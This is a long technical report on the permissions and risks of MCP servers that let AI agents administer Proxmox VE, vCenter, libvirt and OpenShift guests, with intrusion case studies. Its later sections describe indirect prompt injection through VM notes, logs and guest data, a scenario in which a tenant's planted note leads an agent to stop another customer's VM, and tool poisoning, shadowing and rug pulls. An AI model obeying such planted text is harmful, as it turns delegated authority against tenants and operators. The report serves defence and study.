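`VM.Monitor` is named after the QEMU monitor, a text console for inspecting and controlling a running QEMU process. The mcp-proxmox README describes the privilege as access to this monitor "for metrics". Before Proxmox VE 9, the privilege also let its holder run any command inside a guest.

Fiona Ebner, a developer at Proxmox, proposed removing the `VM.Monitor` privilege on 17 July 2025. In *replace ambiguously named VM.Monitor privilege*, the cover letter to nine patches, Ebner (2025) explained that most of the API calls that checked the privilege were for the QEMU guest agent. The only other use was the monitor itself, where `VM.Monitor` alone allowed just the `info` and `help` commands, and anything more also required `Sys.Modify`. The privilege therefore gave close to read-only access to the monitor, and its power came from the guest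 agent calls.

The patch in Ebner (2025), *api*, replaces the old permission checks and shows that command execution was among those calls. The calls for running a command in a guest, reading a file, writing a file and setting a user's password had all checked only `VM.Monitor` on the guest's path. Harmless queries, such as the one for the guest's operating system, had used the same check, so an administrator who wanted to allow them had to allow command execution as well.

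Proxmox VE 9 has five privileges in place of this one. The documentation patch, Ebner (2025), in *user management*, describes them as follows:

| Privilege | What it allows through the guest agent |
|---|---|
| `VM.GuestAgent.Audit` | Informational commands |
| `VM.GuestAgent.FileRead` | Reading files in the guest |
| `VM.GuestAgent.FileWrite` | Writing files in the guest |
| `VM.GuestAgent.FileSystemMgmt` | Freezing, thawing and trimming file systems |
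| `VM.GuestAgent.Unrestricted` | Any guest-agent command, including running programs |

Shutting down or suspending a guest through the agent now requires `VM.PowerMgmt`. According to the release notes in Proxmox's *Roadmap*, the QEMU monitor requires `Sys.Audit` for basic information and `Sys.Modify` for most other commands, and only root can run some commands.

Another Proxmox developer, Thomas Lamprecht, applied the patches the day Ebner sent them, and version 9.0 came out on 5 August 2025. Administrators have to adapt their own roles after the upgrade. A checklist script finds the roles that need attention, and a message Ebner added to it explains what each new privilege allows (Ebner, 2025, *pve8to9*).

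The predefined roles changed too. *add VM.GuestAgent privileges* (Ebner, 2025), the patch that defines the new privileges, groups unrestricted agent access with `VM.Allocate`, and file reading and writing with `VM.Console` and `VM.PowerMgmt`. The second group matches Proxmox's description of `PVEVMUser`, so on version 9 that role appears to include reading and writing files inside guests. It did not on version 8, where `VM.Monitor` belonged with the administrators' privileges. An administrator who gave an MCP server `PVEVMUser` just for restarts should check what the role now contains.

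The mcp-proxmox README still recommends `VM.Monitor`, and the advice has different consequences on the two versions:

- **On version 8**, a user who grants `VM.Monitor` for the sake of metrics also lets the token run commands in every guest on the path that has a working guest agent. The server's command tool needs this. Someone who wants only basic status information can leave the privilege out, since the README itself lists `VM.Audit` for that purpose.
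- **On version 9**, nobody can grant `VM.Monitor`, because it no longer exists. The other 14 privileges include none for the guest agent, so Proxmox VE refuses the command tool until an administrator adds `VM.GuestAgent.Unrestricted`, which the README doesn't mention.

A community Proxmox VE plug-in for Terraform, a program that creates infrastructure from configuration files, had also relied on the old privilege. In *feat(docs): update compatibility notes for PVE 9.x*, Boldyrev changed the plug-in's permission examples from `VM.Monitor` to `VM.GuestAgent.Audit`. If the new informational privilege is enough for those examples, users who followed them on version 8 had given their automation account the right to run commands in guests when it only needed to read information.

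### vCenter

In VMware's vCenter, a permission likewise gives a role to a user or group on an object in the inventory, such as a folder, a cluster or a single virtual machine. It can also apply to the objects below, and a permission set lower down overrides an inherited one. Like Proxmox VE, vCenter has ready-made roles for read-only access and no access.

vCenter has separate privileges for powering a guest on, powering it off, resetting it and suspending it. Rebooting the guest's operating system requires the reset privilege, so an administrator can let an agent restart a guest without letting it switch the guest off. vCenter also has separate privileges for querying a guest, modifying it and running programs in it through VMware Tools.

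Permissions are harder to narrow for operations that touch several objects. To clone a guest, an account needs rights on the original, the destination folder, the computing resources and the storage. Someone who adds these rights one at a time may be refused several times before the clone succeeds, while granting a role on the whole data centre avoids these refusals.

A program normally connects to vCenter through a service account, an account made for software rather than a person. An MCP server that logs in with the account's password gets all of the account's permissions, much like an unseparated token on Proxmox VE. The main safeguard is to create an account for that server alone. If the administrator reuses the backup software's account, the agent may be able to read every disk in the data centre, because backup software often needs that right.

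### Libvirt

In its usual configuration, libvirt offers far less choice. Programs on the host reach its system-wide service through one of two sockets, local connection points that the operating system protects. One allows read-only use and the other full use. On many Linux distributions, members of the `libvirt` group can use the full-access socket without a password.

Full use of this socket amounts to root access on the host. A caller can define a new guest and attach any of the host's disks to it, including the one that holds the host's operating system. The caller can then start the guest and read or change that disk from inside it. Adding an MCP server's account to the `libvirt` group instead of running the server as root therefore gives the host little protection.

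For remote hosts, rzippert's libvirt-mcp connects over SSH, so it needs an SSH account that can use the libvirt socket. By default, this account can also open a command line on the host. An administrator can restrict the SSH key to the one program that libvirt needs, but the key still gives full access to the socket.

Libvirt has an optional system of finer permissions that uses polkit, a Linux service that decides whether a program may perform a privileged action. An administrator can write rules that let one account start or reset one named guest and do nothing else. The system is off by default, and the administrator has to write the rules as small scripts. The rules also have to prevent the account from changing a guest's definition, because an account with that right can still attach the host's disks to the guest.

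mcqemu involves no separate management account, since it starts QEMU itself. Its rights are those of the operating-system account that runs it, so the administrator has to restrict it with file permissions, a container or a separate computer.

### OpenShift Virtualization

OpenShift Virtualization relies on Kubernetes role-based access control. A role lists types of object, the verbs its holder may use on them (such as "get", "update" or "delete") and, optionally, the names of particular objects. A binding gives the role to a user, a group or a service account, either in one namespace or across the cluster. Roles can only add rights, and Kubernetes has no counterpart to `NoAccess`, so an administrator can't grant access to a whole namespace and then exclude one machine.

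KubeVirt, the open-source project on which OpenShift Virtualization is based, treats a restart as an object type of its own. The rules for restarting one machine, here named `web-1`, can be as narrow as this:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["subresources.kubevirt.io"]
  resources: ["virtualmachines/restart"]
  resourceNames: ["web-1"]
  verbs: ["update"]
- apiGroups: ["kubevirt.io"]
  resources: ["virtualmachines"]
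  resourceNames: ["web-1"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Whether an MCP server can work with such a narrow role depends on how its developer wrote it. The "start" action in Red Hat's `vm_lifecycle` tool changes the run strategy in the virtual machine's definition. The server's account therefore needs permission to update the whole definition, because Kubernetes can't limit that permission to one field. This also lets the account change the machine's disks and networks, even though KubeVirt offers a narrower permission just for starting it.

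The built-in roles are broad as well. An agent given the Kubernetes role `edit` so that it can change virtual machines can also run commands in pods, including the pods that contain running guests. A local MCP server that uses an administrator's credentials file has all of that administrator's permissions, which often cover the whole cluster. To narrow them, the administrator has to create a service account with its own role and configure the server to use that account's credentials.

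The four platforms compare as follows for the task of restarting one guest:

| Platform | Narrowest grant | What else the grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Proxmox VE | `VM.Audit` and `VM.PowerMgmt` on one guest | Stopping and resetting the guest |
| vCenter | The reset privilege on one guest, plus read access | A hard reset |
| Libvirt, usual configuration | Full use of the system socket | Root access to the host |
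| Libvirt with polkit rules | Restart operations on one named guest | Little, if the rules are correct |
| OpenShift Virtualization | The restart permission for one named machine | Little, if the server uses that permission |

### Why grants tend to grow

Most of these platforms can restrict an agent to a few operations on a few guests, but several features of MCP servers encourage administrators to grant broader permissions.

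The typical server uses one credential for all its tools. For example, mcp-proxmox reads a single token from its settings and uses it both to list guests and to delete them. The token therefore needs every privilege that any user of the server will want. If the agent has to add a cluster-wide firewall rule even once, the administrator must give the token a privilege such as `Sys.Modify`, and the token keeps that privilege afterwards, even when the agent is only reading logs.

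A refused call can also lead users to grant more permissions. When Proxmox VE rejects a request for lack of privileges, mcp-proxmox's troubleshooting advice is the same as its setup advice, which is to untick privilege separation or assign the listed privileges. The list omits `VM.Backup`, so a token with only the listed privileges can't make a backup. Of the two remedies, only unticking privilege separation can fix this, and only if the token's owner has broad rights. To grant just the missing privilege, a user has to find it in Proxmox's own documentation.

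The gilby125 server also gives this kind of advice to the model. If the agent requests a host's detailed status while the server is in basic mode, the server returns instructions for enabling elevated mode and a note that the token needs `Sys.Audit`. The model is likely to pass these on to the user as the next step. Pkg Stats reproduces the project's warning that elevated mode enables 49 destructive tools, so a user who only wanted to see how busy a host is may also enable deletion. The token's privileges could still block deletion unless the user has given it full access.

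Narrow roles take more work to set up and maintain. The restart example took five commands, while full access only requires ticking one box. For a server with 34 tools, an administrator has to work out which API calls each tool makes, then look up the privileges and paths each call requires in Proxmox's API reference. Roles can also go out of date, as every custom role that included `VM.Monitor` did when version 9 was released. A token with all of root's privileges would have kept working through that upgrade unchanged.

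Nothing in this process prompts anyone to remove unnecessary privileges, because they don't cause errors as missing ones do. Proxmox VE 9.3 may help a little, since its web interface now includes an API access log, according to Help Net Security. An administrator could let a server run for a few weeks, check which calls it makes and remove the privileges that none of them need. Expiry dates on tokens would also force periodic reviews. Proxmox VE supports them, but the setup instructions for mcp-proxmox and ProxmoxMCP-Plus don't suggest setting one.

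## What can be done to guests, hosts and backups with those permissions?

A privilege often gives the caller more than its name suggests. For example, cloning a payroll server with `VM.Clone` also copies the payroll data. What the caller can do also depends on conditions such as whether the guest encrypts its disk, and on the account's other privileges. Two privileges that seem harmless separately can give an account full control of a guest if it holds both.

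### Running commands inside a guest

On Proxmox VE and libvirt, commands for a guest go to the QEMU guest agent, which doesn't require the caller to log in. In SUSE's libvirt examples, the caller supplies only the guest's name and the agent command. The agent normally runs as root on Linux or as the system account on Windows, so its commands have full rights. According to QEMU's documentation, the guest's administrator can restrict the agent to a list of allowed commands.

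VMware's guest operations require authentication inside the guest. The *vSAN Management API* reference from Broadcom, VMware's owner, calls a name and password "the typical method". The credentials are sent with each call. According to Broadcom, the separate operation for obtaining other kinds of guest credentials requires no vCenter privilege, which makes sense if the guest accepts or rejects them. An authenticated caller can start and end programs, transfer small files and change the Windows registry, according to VMware's *Running Guest OS Operations*.

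| | QEMU guest agent | VMware guest operations |
|---|---|---|
| Login inside the guest | None | Usually a username and password |
| Rights of the command | Normally full rights | Those of the guest account |
| What a stolen management credential allows by itself | Commands in every guest in its scope that runs the agent | No commands until the thief also has a guest login |
| How the guest's administrator can limit it | By listing the agent commands to allow | Through the guest account's password and rights |

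An MCP server that runs commands in vSphere guests needs guest passwords as well as its vCenter login. These passwords have to be in either the server's settings or the model's conversation. If forty guests share one administrator password, and it is stored in the same settings file as the vCenter login, VMware's requirement for a separate guest login adds very little protection.

Proxmox VE 9 has separate privileges for parts of the guest agent's work, but some of them allow more than they appear to. A caller with `VM.GuestAgent.FileWrite` can run commands indirectly by changing a file that the guest will later execute. In the patch by Ebner, `VM.GuestAgent.FileRead` covers files of up to 16 MiB, which is more than enough for private keys and database passwords. A caller with `VM.GuestAgent.FileSystemMgmt` can cause an outage by freezing the guest's file system, because programs then hang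 when they try to write. The informational privilege is much safer, though it reveals who is logged in and which networks the guest is on.

If a caller sets a new password or adds an SSH key inside the guest, revoking the API token doesn't undo the change, so the caller can still have access to the guest.

### Copying disks and memory

A caller who can't run anything in a guest may still be able to read all of the guest's data from a clone or a backup. The caller needs somewhere to put the copy and a way to open it, such as a second guest the caller controls. Permission to take snapshots isn't enough on its own, because a snapshot stays on the platform's storage until someone clones or exports it.

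In 2025, intruders used a simpler variant that didn't require copying the disk. *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025), by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes attacks on vSphere by a criminal group that it calls UNC3944 and others call Scattered Spider. The group looked for a domain controller, the server that holds a Windows network's accounts and scrambled passwords. It switched this guest off, attached its disk to a forgotten virtual machine, copied the account database and then put everything back. Security software inside the domain controller couldn't detect the theft because the guest was off.

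Mandiant calls vSphere's encryption of virtual machines "the definitive technical block" against this attack. That claim holds for an agent's account with a narrower role, but it seems too strong for an intruder with the full Administrator role, which includes vSphere's encryption privileges by default.

Some snapshots also include the guest's memory, which contains the passwords and encryption keys in use. On Proxmox VE, an account with `Sys.Modify` can read a running guest's memory through the QEMU monitor. The mcp-proxmox setup guide recommends this permission for managing firewall rules.

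Ebner sorted the monitor's commands by the privilege they should require. Only root can save a guest's memory to a file, because the caller could choose any file on the host. Printing memory from a given address needs only `Sys.Modify`, so this division protects the host's files better than the guest's secrets. It is reasonable for people who already administer the host, but less so for a token that was given `Sys.Modify` so the agent could open a port.

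Software flaws have also widened access to disks. Proxmox (2026) disclosed in August that its checks were incomplete when a caller added an unused disk volume to a guest, so a token limited to one guest could reach volumes outside its scope. Updated versions no longer allow this.

### Login settings and the console

The privilege `VM.Config.Cloudinit` covers the login settings that the host passes to cloud-init. If the guest accepts a caller's changes to them, the caller can log in like any other user. The guest must have cloud-init installed, and Proxmox notes that these settings normally take effect only on first boot or after a change to the guest's instance ID, which cloud-init uses to recognise a new machine. The privilege may therefore give a caller no immediate access to a guest that has run for years, but it lets the caller decide who can log in to every guest that an agent creates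 from a template.

Before an update in October 2026, the `VM.Config.Network` permission was enough to change the same login settings. An administrator who let an agent manage network adapters also unknowingly let it choose passwords for new guests.

Read-only access also exposed some of this information. Until April 2026, an account with the `PVEAuditor` role could retrieve the hashed cloud-init password. Someone who has the hash can test password guesses on their own computer without triggering a lockout. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51083* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 6.5 out of 10. In October, Proxmox closed a second path to the password field, through a snapshot's saved configuration.

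Console access works like a screen and keyboard plugged into the guest. While the guest is running normally, the caller must still log in, unless an administrator has left a session open. A caller who can also restart the guest can do much more. Many operating systems let a person at the keyboard interrupt start-up and get full rights without a password, if nobody has protected the boot loader or encrypted the disk.

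The vCenter server usually runs as a guest on the hosts it manages. UNC3944 used this to open the server's console, reboot it and become root on it. Mandiant compares this to physical access to the machine. If an agent's account covers "all virtual machines", that may include the vCenter server, which an administrator can easily overlook when drawing up the role.

On Proxmox VE, both the example role `VM_Power-only` and the predefined role `PVEVMUser` combine power control with console access. Either role therefore gives its holder a good chance of taking over an unencrypted guest, although the first role's name suggests that it only allows power control. An agent would need a server that lets it see the screen and send keystrokes, as mcqemu does for its own guests, but a person who steals the token can open the console directly.

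In April 2026, Proxmox fixed a timing flaw that could let a caller with console privilege on one guest take over a console session that someone else was opening to another guest. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51082* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. According to Proxmox, a caller who combined it with a second flaw could potentially hijack a command-line session on the host while an administrator was opening it.

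### Devices, media and networks

A caller who can attach a disc image to a guest, which `PVEVMUser` permits, can read the guest's real disk if they can also restart the guest and make it boot from the image. Booting from the image is often possible from the console, and the guest then runs the image's operating system under the caller's control. Disk encryption inside the guest protects the data unless the guest unlocks its disk automatically.

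The risk of attaching other devices depends on whose they are. A new, empty disk is harmless, but attaching another guest's disk exposes that guest, as in the domain controller theft. Attaching one of the host's physical devices can give the guest direct access to hardware outside the virtual machine. Proxmox VE normally lets accounts other than root pass through only devices that an administrator has mapped.

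An agent that can change a guest's network adapter can change what the guest can reach and what can reach it. If the agent moves a test machine to the production network to fix a connection problem, it may also expose that network to any malware on the machine. A guest with adapters on two networks can become a bridge between them. On Proxmox VE, the account also needs permission to use the target network, so an administrator can prevent an agent from connecting guests to the management network by not granting it permission to use that network.

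Firewall privileges are similar but carry an additional hazard. A wrong rule on one guest affects only that guest, but a wrong rule for the cluster or a bad change to a host's network interface can cut off the management interface, and then neither the agent nor the administrator can repair it remotely.

Firewalls between guests may also do little to stop an intruder who controls the management server. UNC3944 bypassed the rules separating the networks by moving stolen data from a guest to the vCenter server and from there to the internet. *Hardening the Hypervisor*, by the monitoring company Huntress, reports similar attacks on Microsoft's Hyper-V, in which intruders changed virtual switches and disabled security software before deploying ransomware.

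### Reverting, deleting and backups

Reverting a guest to a snapshot discards everything it has written since, including any database records. It can also weaken security by bringing back old passwords, deleted accounts and vulnerabilities that had been patched. An intruder might revert a guest to erase its logs for that period, though logs already sent to another machine survive.

Deleting a guest usually deletes its snapshots too, since they depend on the same disk files. A snapshot therefore helps after a failed software update but doesn't protect against someone with `VM.Allocate`, who can delete the guest.

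On Proxmox VE, an account with `VM.Backup` on a guest and `Datastore.AllocateSpace` on a storage location can back up the guest there, and can normally delete that guest's backups there too. If the agent's role also includes `VM.Allocate`, one token is enough to delete the guest and every backup of it in that location, whether through an attack or a misunderstanding. A separate backup server that rejects all deletion requests for a set period prevents this.

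Until August 2026, any authenticated user or token could stop backups in progress, according to Proxmox. A read-only monitoring token could therefore have been enough to leave a company without a recent backup, and the company might not have noticed until it needed one.

UNC3944 deleted backups before it encrypted anything. It logged in to the backup server with the administrator account it had already stolen, or added its own account to the backup administrators' group, and then removed backup jobs, snapshots and storage. Mandiant attributes this to companies using the same privileged accounts for virtual machines and backups. It recommends a backup server with separate logins, and storage that prevents anyone from deleting a backup before its retention period ends.

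Someone who takes over a backup server can also take over the hosts if the server has root access to them. Veeam's *Account Permissions*, from the maker of a widely used backup program, requires that the backup server's account on a Proxmox VE host have root privileges. An administrator who gives an agent a limited Proxmox VE token, but also access to the backup server, may therefore have given it root through that server.

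### From guests to the host

Control of guests means being able to do anything to the guests in one's scope, while control of the host means having root on the physical machine, where access rules no longer apply. Root can read the disks and memory of all guests on that machine, including any that an administrator excluded from the agent's role. In a Proxmox VE cluster, root on one host can normally log in to the others.

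Each platform puts the boundary in a different place:

| Platform | Permissions that reach the host |
|---|---|
| Proxmox VE | Root's own account; `Sys.Modify` for many host settings; `Permissions.Modify` on `/`, since its holder can grant the `Administrator` role |
| vSphere | Changing a host's services and accounts; console and power control over the vCenter server's own virtual machine |
| Libvirt | Full use of the system socket |
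| OpenShift Virtualization | Creating privileged pods, which run with the host's own rights |

On Proxmox VE, `Sys.Console` opens a host's command line, though anyone except root still has to log in there. Ebner's list for the QEMU monitor also reserves commands for root if they can write to a file of the caller's choice, add a device or open a network service on the host.

In vSphere, UNC3944 moved from vCenter to the hosts by turning on SSH on them and resetting their root passwords. The Administrator role allows both, so UNC3944 did not need to exploit a software flaw. Version 8 of VMware's host software, ESXi, has a setting that stops vCenter users from changing the root password, but an administrator has to turn it on.

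Flaws can move the boundary until someone installs the update. Proxmox (2026) and its later advisories describe several in which a privilege over guests, containers or backups reached further than intended. (A container is a lighter alternative to a virtual machine that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.)

| Disclosed in 2026 | What the caller needed | What the flaw allowed |
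|---|---|---|
| May | Permission to change a container's configuration | Running code on the host as root |
| August | `Sys.Incoming`, for receiving guests from another cluster | Adding values to the host's QEMU command line |
| September | Permission to upload a container image that someone then uses | Running commands on the host as root |
| October | Permission to upload and import a packaged virtual machine | Adding arguments to a program that the host runs as root |
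| October | `VM.Backup` for a guest number, and storage space | Restoring files from the backup of a host with the same number |

Users are likely to ask agents to import images, and those images may come from unknown sources. An agent acting in good faith could have triggered the September and October import flaws by importing a file that an attacker had prepared.

Another September advisory described a flaw in the web interface that let a caller with `VM.Config.Cloudinit` or `VM.Config.Network` put a script in one of a guest's settings. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the panel for that setting. If a root user opened it, the script could act with root's access.

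Commands inside a guest can also reach the host when the hypervisor has an escape flaw. Proxmox disclosed two such flaws in 2026. Januscape, disclosed in July, required that the host let guests run their own virtual machines. PwnEscape, disclosed in October, was exploitable through the standard virtual network hardware. An agent that administers the hypervisor already has authority over the boundary between guest and host, but an agent confined in a virtual machine needs flaws of this kind to get out. In Dinaburg's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a model used such flaws to break out of a test machine.

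### A container command that ran on the host

CVE-2026-16658 shows how a management tool can cross this boundary without an attack. The flaw concerns a plug-in for Ansible, not an MCP server. Ansible is a program that configures many machines from written lists of tasks. The plug-in runs tasks inside Proxmox VE containers by logging in to the host over SSH as root and having the host run a command in the container.

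According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16658* (2026), the plug-in joined the words of that command into one line without quoting them. The host's shell read the line first, so if the command contained a special symbol such as `>`, which sends output to a file, the host acted on the symbol and only the rest reached the container.

Jake Badoino, who reported the flaw, found it in production. A task that should have replaced a container's list of DNS servers silently replaced the host's list instead. The same flaw could have let anyone able to influence a task's text run any command on the host as root.

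The plug-in's file-copying functions quoted their input correctly, so its developers evidently knew of the danger and missed one place. The flaw was in every version of the plug-in, and a second Ansible collection contained an older copy. The report dates from 22 July 2026, and Red Hat's entry still listed no corrected version when it was last changed on 31 August.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16658* lists a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 for the flaw, while Debian's *CVE-2026-16658* calls it a minor issue that doesn't warrant a separate security update. Both assessments are defensible. At many sites, the people who write the tasks already have root on the host and gain nothing from the flaw, but the high score fits a site where someone with access to a single container supplies the commands. An MCP server with the same mistake would be closer to the second case, since a model would write the commands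 and might base them on text from the container.

Proxmox VE's access rules couldn't have prevented any of this, because the plug-in logged in to the host over SSH and bypassed the permission system. A Terraform plug-in for Proxmox VE had a comparable problem in its setup instructions. NIST's *CVE-2026-25499 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the instructions suggested a rule that let the plug-in's SSH account edit any file on the system. Version 0.93.1 fixed the problem. An administrator who reviews only the API token would miss both problems.

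### What intruders gain from hypervisor administration

UNC3944's attacks began with a phone call in which a member of the group pretended to be an employee and persuaded the IT help desk to reset a password. With that account, the group searched internal documents for the names of vSphere administrators, then called again as one of them. The resulting login gave it access to vCenter, from which it took the hosts, the domain controller's disk and the backups in turn. Finally, it switched off the guests and encrypted their disk files from the host.

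Mandiant says the whole sequence, from first access to ransomware, can take "mere hours", while more traditional attacks take days or weeks of preparation. This is partly because the usual security software can't run on vCenter or ESXi, so it doesn't detect what happens there. VPN Central's *Rogue VM in VMware vSphere Tied to Muddled Libra Reveals Clear TTPs* reports a similar case, which Unit 42's security researchers attribute to the same group under another name. About two hours after getting in, the intruders were using their own virtual machine inside the victim's vSphere system, and they too copied files from domain controllers' disks.

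Spies use the same position to stay hidden. *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026) describes intruders who establish themselves in the virtualization layer, beneath the guests. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, reports that intruders with this malware went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

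The best available figures for scale come from Huntress. *Researchers spot 700 percent increase in hypervisor ransomware attacks* (Sharwood, 2025) reports that hypervisors played a part in 3% of malicious encryption in Huntress's cases in the first half of 2025, and 25% in the second half up to early December. This roughly eightfold rise describes the customers of one company, and a few busy criminal groups could account for much of it. Techzine's *Ransomware increasingly targeting hypervisors* repeats the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

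Kutscher supports the direction of the trend but gives no percentage for hypervisors. Mandiant's investigators, who spent more than 500,000 hours on incidents in 2025, saw ransomware groups systematically attack backups, login services and virtualization management. A group that encrypts a hypervisor's storage can disable all the virtual machines on it at once.

Attackers have also targeted Proxmox VE. In September 2026, Proxmox warned of a flaw in version 7 that let anyone who could reach the management interface log in without a password, by default even as root. Several people had reported the flaw within two days, along with attacks already using it. Proxmox no longer supports version 7, and no supported version has the flaw.

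These intruders were people using stolen accounts, and none of the reports describes an attack through an MCP server. They do indicate how useful such a server's credential would be to an attacker. UNC3944 needed two phone calls and a search through internal documents to get administrative access to vCenter, and an MCP server with the same access may keep its password in a settings file on someone's laptop. Some malware already looks for configuration files. Kutscher mentions QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that checks infected computers for AI command-line tools and gives any it finds a prepared prompt to search for these files.

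## How can text written by an attacker steer the agent?

An attacker who can't steal an MCP server's credential may still be able to use it by writing text that the agent will read. The model receives the administrator's request, the tool definitions and the results of earlier calls as one text. Labels mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train their models to follow instructions only from the user. But training doesn't enforce this as strictly as an access rule would, so indirect prompt injection sometimes succeeds. Administrators' agents are exposed to it because people with far fewer rights write much of the text in a virtualized data centre.

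### Where less privileged people can write

The README of ISH2YU's VMware MCP, as Glama reproduces it, calls prompt injection through a VM annotation "a real risk". An annotation is the free-text notes field that vSphere keeps for each guest. Agents can read text from less privileged people in several other places too:

| Text | Who can write it | Tools that return it |
|---|---|---|
| A guest's notes | Accounts that may edit the guest's general settings (`VM.Config.Options` on Proxmox VE) | Tools that show a guest's full record, such as `vsphere_get_vm` |
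| Names of guests and snapshots | Accounts that may rename the guest or take snapshots | `vsphere_list_vms`, `vsphere_list_snapshots` |
| Data the guest reports, such as its hostname, file systems and logged-in users | Anyone with root in the guest | `vsphere_get_vm`, Red Hat's `vm_guest_info` |
| Command output and files from a guest | Anyone with root in the guest, and often its ordinary users | The command and file tools of mcp-proxmox, Proxmox MCP Server, mcvsphere and mcqemu |
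| Application logs in a guest | Anyone whose input the application logs, with or without an account | The same command and file tools |
| The platform's events and tasks | Accounts that act on the platform, and people who try to log in | `vsphere_list_events`, `vsphere_list_tasks` |
| Screenshots of the console | Anyone who can put text on the guest's screen | The screenshot tools of mcqemu and libvirt-mcp |

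An attacker can fit the most text in the notes field. Proxmox VE accepts about 8,000 characters there, while a Linux hostname has at most 64. Administrators also use notes for maintenance instructions, so an attacker's instruction doesn't look out of place.

An attacker needs no rights on the platform to control the data a guest reports. Someone with root in the guest can replace VMware Tools or the QEMU guest agent with a program that reports any text. The length limit on hostnames wouldn't apply to that program unless the management interface shortened what it received.

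Even more people can put text into logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower (2026)* assumes an attacker with no credentials who sends traffic to a company's public services and lets the logging system record it. vCenter records the username typed in each failed login, so anyone who can reach its login page can put a few words into the event list. *Agentic Cloud Decoys (2026)* points out that accurate logging delivers the attacker's words to every program that reads the log. Removing those words would leave investigators with a less reliable record.

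Injected text can do harm even if the agent has no tools for changing anything. The attacks in *Poisoning the Watchtower* aim to make a model label a malicious event as harmless, or leave it out of a summary, so that nobody responds to the intrusion.

An agent that can write notes can also spread an attacker's text. VMware MCP's `vsphere_reconfigure_vm` changes a guest's notes as well as its memory and processors. An agent that followed an instruction in one guest's notes could copy it into other guests' notes, where a later session would read it.

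### A tenant's note and another customer's guest

Suppose a hosting company runs Proxmox VE and lets each tenant edit the settings of their own guest. One tenant controls VM 101, and another owns VM 102. The company's MCP server uses a token with `PVEVMAdmin` on `/vms` because its administrators ask the agent to do many kinds of work on guests.

The tenant writes an instruction in the notes of VM 101. Some days later, an administrator asks the agent for an inventory report that includes the purpose of each guest, which the company records in the notes. The agent reads every guest's notes, including the tenant's instruction to stop VM 102, which is written as a step the report requires. The model then calls the tool that stops VM 102.

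Proxmox VE checks each request as follows. The last row shows what would happen if the tenant tried to do the same thing directly.

| Request | Account | Privilege checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the notes of VM 101 | Tenant | `VM.Config.Options` on `/vms/101` | Allowed |
| Read each guest's configuration | MCP server | `VM.Audit` on each guest's path | Allowed |
| Stop VM 102 | MCP server | `VM.PowerMgmt` on `/vms/102` | Allowed |
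| Stop VM 102 directly | Tenant | `VM.PowerMgmt` on `/vms/102` | Refused |

The first three requests are authorized, and none exploits a software flaw. The MCP server is a confused deputy because it uses its authority over VM 102 on behalf of a tenant who has none. Proxmox VE logs the stop under the MCP server's account, and the tenant's only recorded action is an edit to their own notes.

An administrator can start VM 102 again, but other actions would have longer-lasting effects. If the company used Proxmox MCP Server, which has tools for access rules, the tenant could use the note to request a role on VM 102 for their own account. The server's token could grant this role because `PVEVMAdmin` includes `VM.Allocate`. The tenant could then use their own login to open the other customer's guest.

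The administrator may well receive a correct report that doesn't mention VM 102. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if it was concealed in most of its test scenarios, and people still managed thousands of successful attacks. The agent's tool history would show the extra call, but the administrator would have to look for it among the calls that read the other guests.

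### Instructions from other MCP servers

Text can also reach the model through tool definitions. In tool poisoning, whoever runs an MCP server puts instructions for the model in a tool's description.

A malicious hypervisor server already has the credential and can call the management interface directly, so its developer doesn't need tool poisoning. The method is more useful to an attacker whose server has no access to the hypervisor, such as a note-taking server that the administrator has connected to the same AI application. MCP keeps servers from reading each other's messages, but the model reads the tool descriptions from all of them. In the note-taking tool's description, the attacker could tell the model to collect the guests' configurations with the hypervisor server's tools and include them in the next note. The note-taking server would then receive the data as an ordinary parameter.

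A malicious server can also use tool shadowing, which means offering a tool with the same name as a legitimate one so that the model's call goes to the wrong server.

Reading every description before approving a server does not protect against a "rug pull", in which the server changes a description after approval. The operator of an HTTP server can do this at any time, while a stdio server would normally need a package update. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and found that none compared a server's new descriptions with its old ones. The maintainers of an official MCP toolkit rejected their report of the problem, replying that the AI application should protect against it by reviewing tool calls.

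*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes a case in which altered instructions reached real users through a related route. An attacker got a prompt into an editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete cloud storage and user accounts and to terminate EC2 instances (Amazon's virtual machines). Amazon reported that a syntax error kept the prompt from running.

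An attacker can steer the agent even when all the connected servers work as designed, and two servers are enough. A support desk server returns tickets that customers wrote, and one of those tickets could contain an instruction to use the hypervisor server. If a server for email or web requests is also connected, the agent can send data out through it. For example, a ticket might lead the agent to read a password file in a guest and email it to the attacker.

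An agent connected only to a hypervisor server has fewer ways to send data out, but it may still be able to write what it learned about VM 102 into the notes of VM 101, where VM 101's tenant can read it.

### Tests of poisoned tools

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, is one of the earlier systematic tests. Its February 2026 revision covers 17 types of attack, each run 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. Tool poisoning succeeded every time on all three. Rug pulls succeeded in 73% to 93% of runs, and tool shadowing in 7% to 53%. Each percentage measures how reliably a particular attack works when repeated, which gives little indication of how many different attacks a model would resist.

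*When the Manual Lies (2026)* also found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet followed malicious descriptions very often. The five most capable models did so in over 89% of cases. The paper's term for this is the "Paradox of Capability", since a model that follows complicated instructions well will also follow complicated malicious ones.

Tests on newer models don't support this as a general rule. On 22–24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested combinations of 18 models, 12 framework configurations and 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had access to two MCP servers, a legitimate one with five tools for files and web requests, and a malicious one with poisoned descriptions. The user's request was harmless. An attack counted as successful if the agent read a planted secret file or directed a call at the attacker's address.

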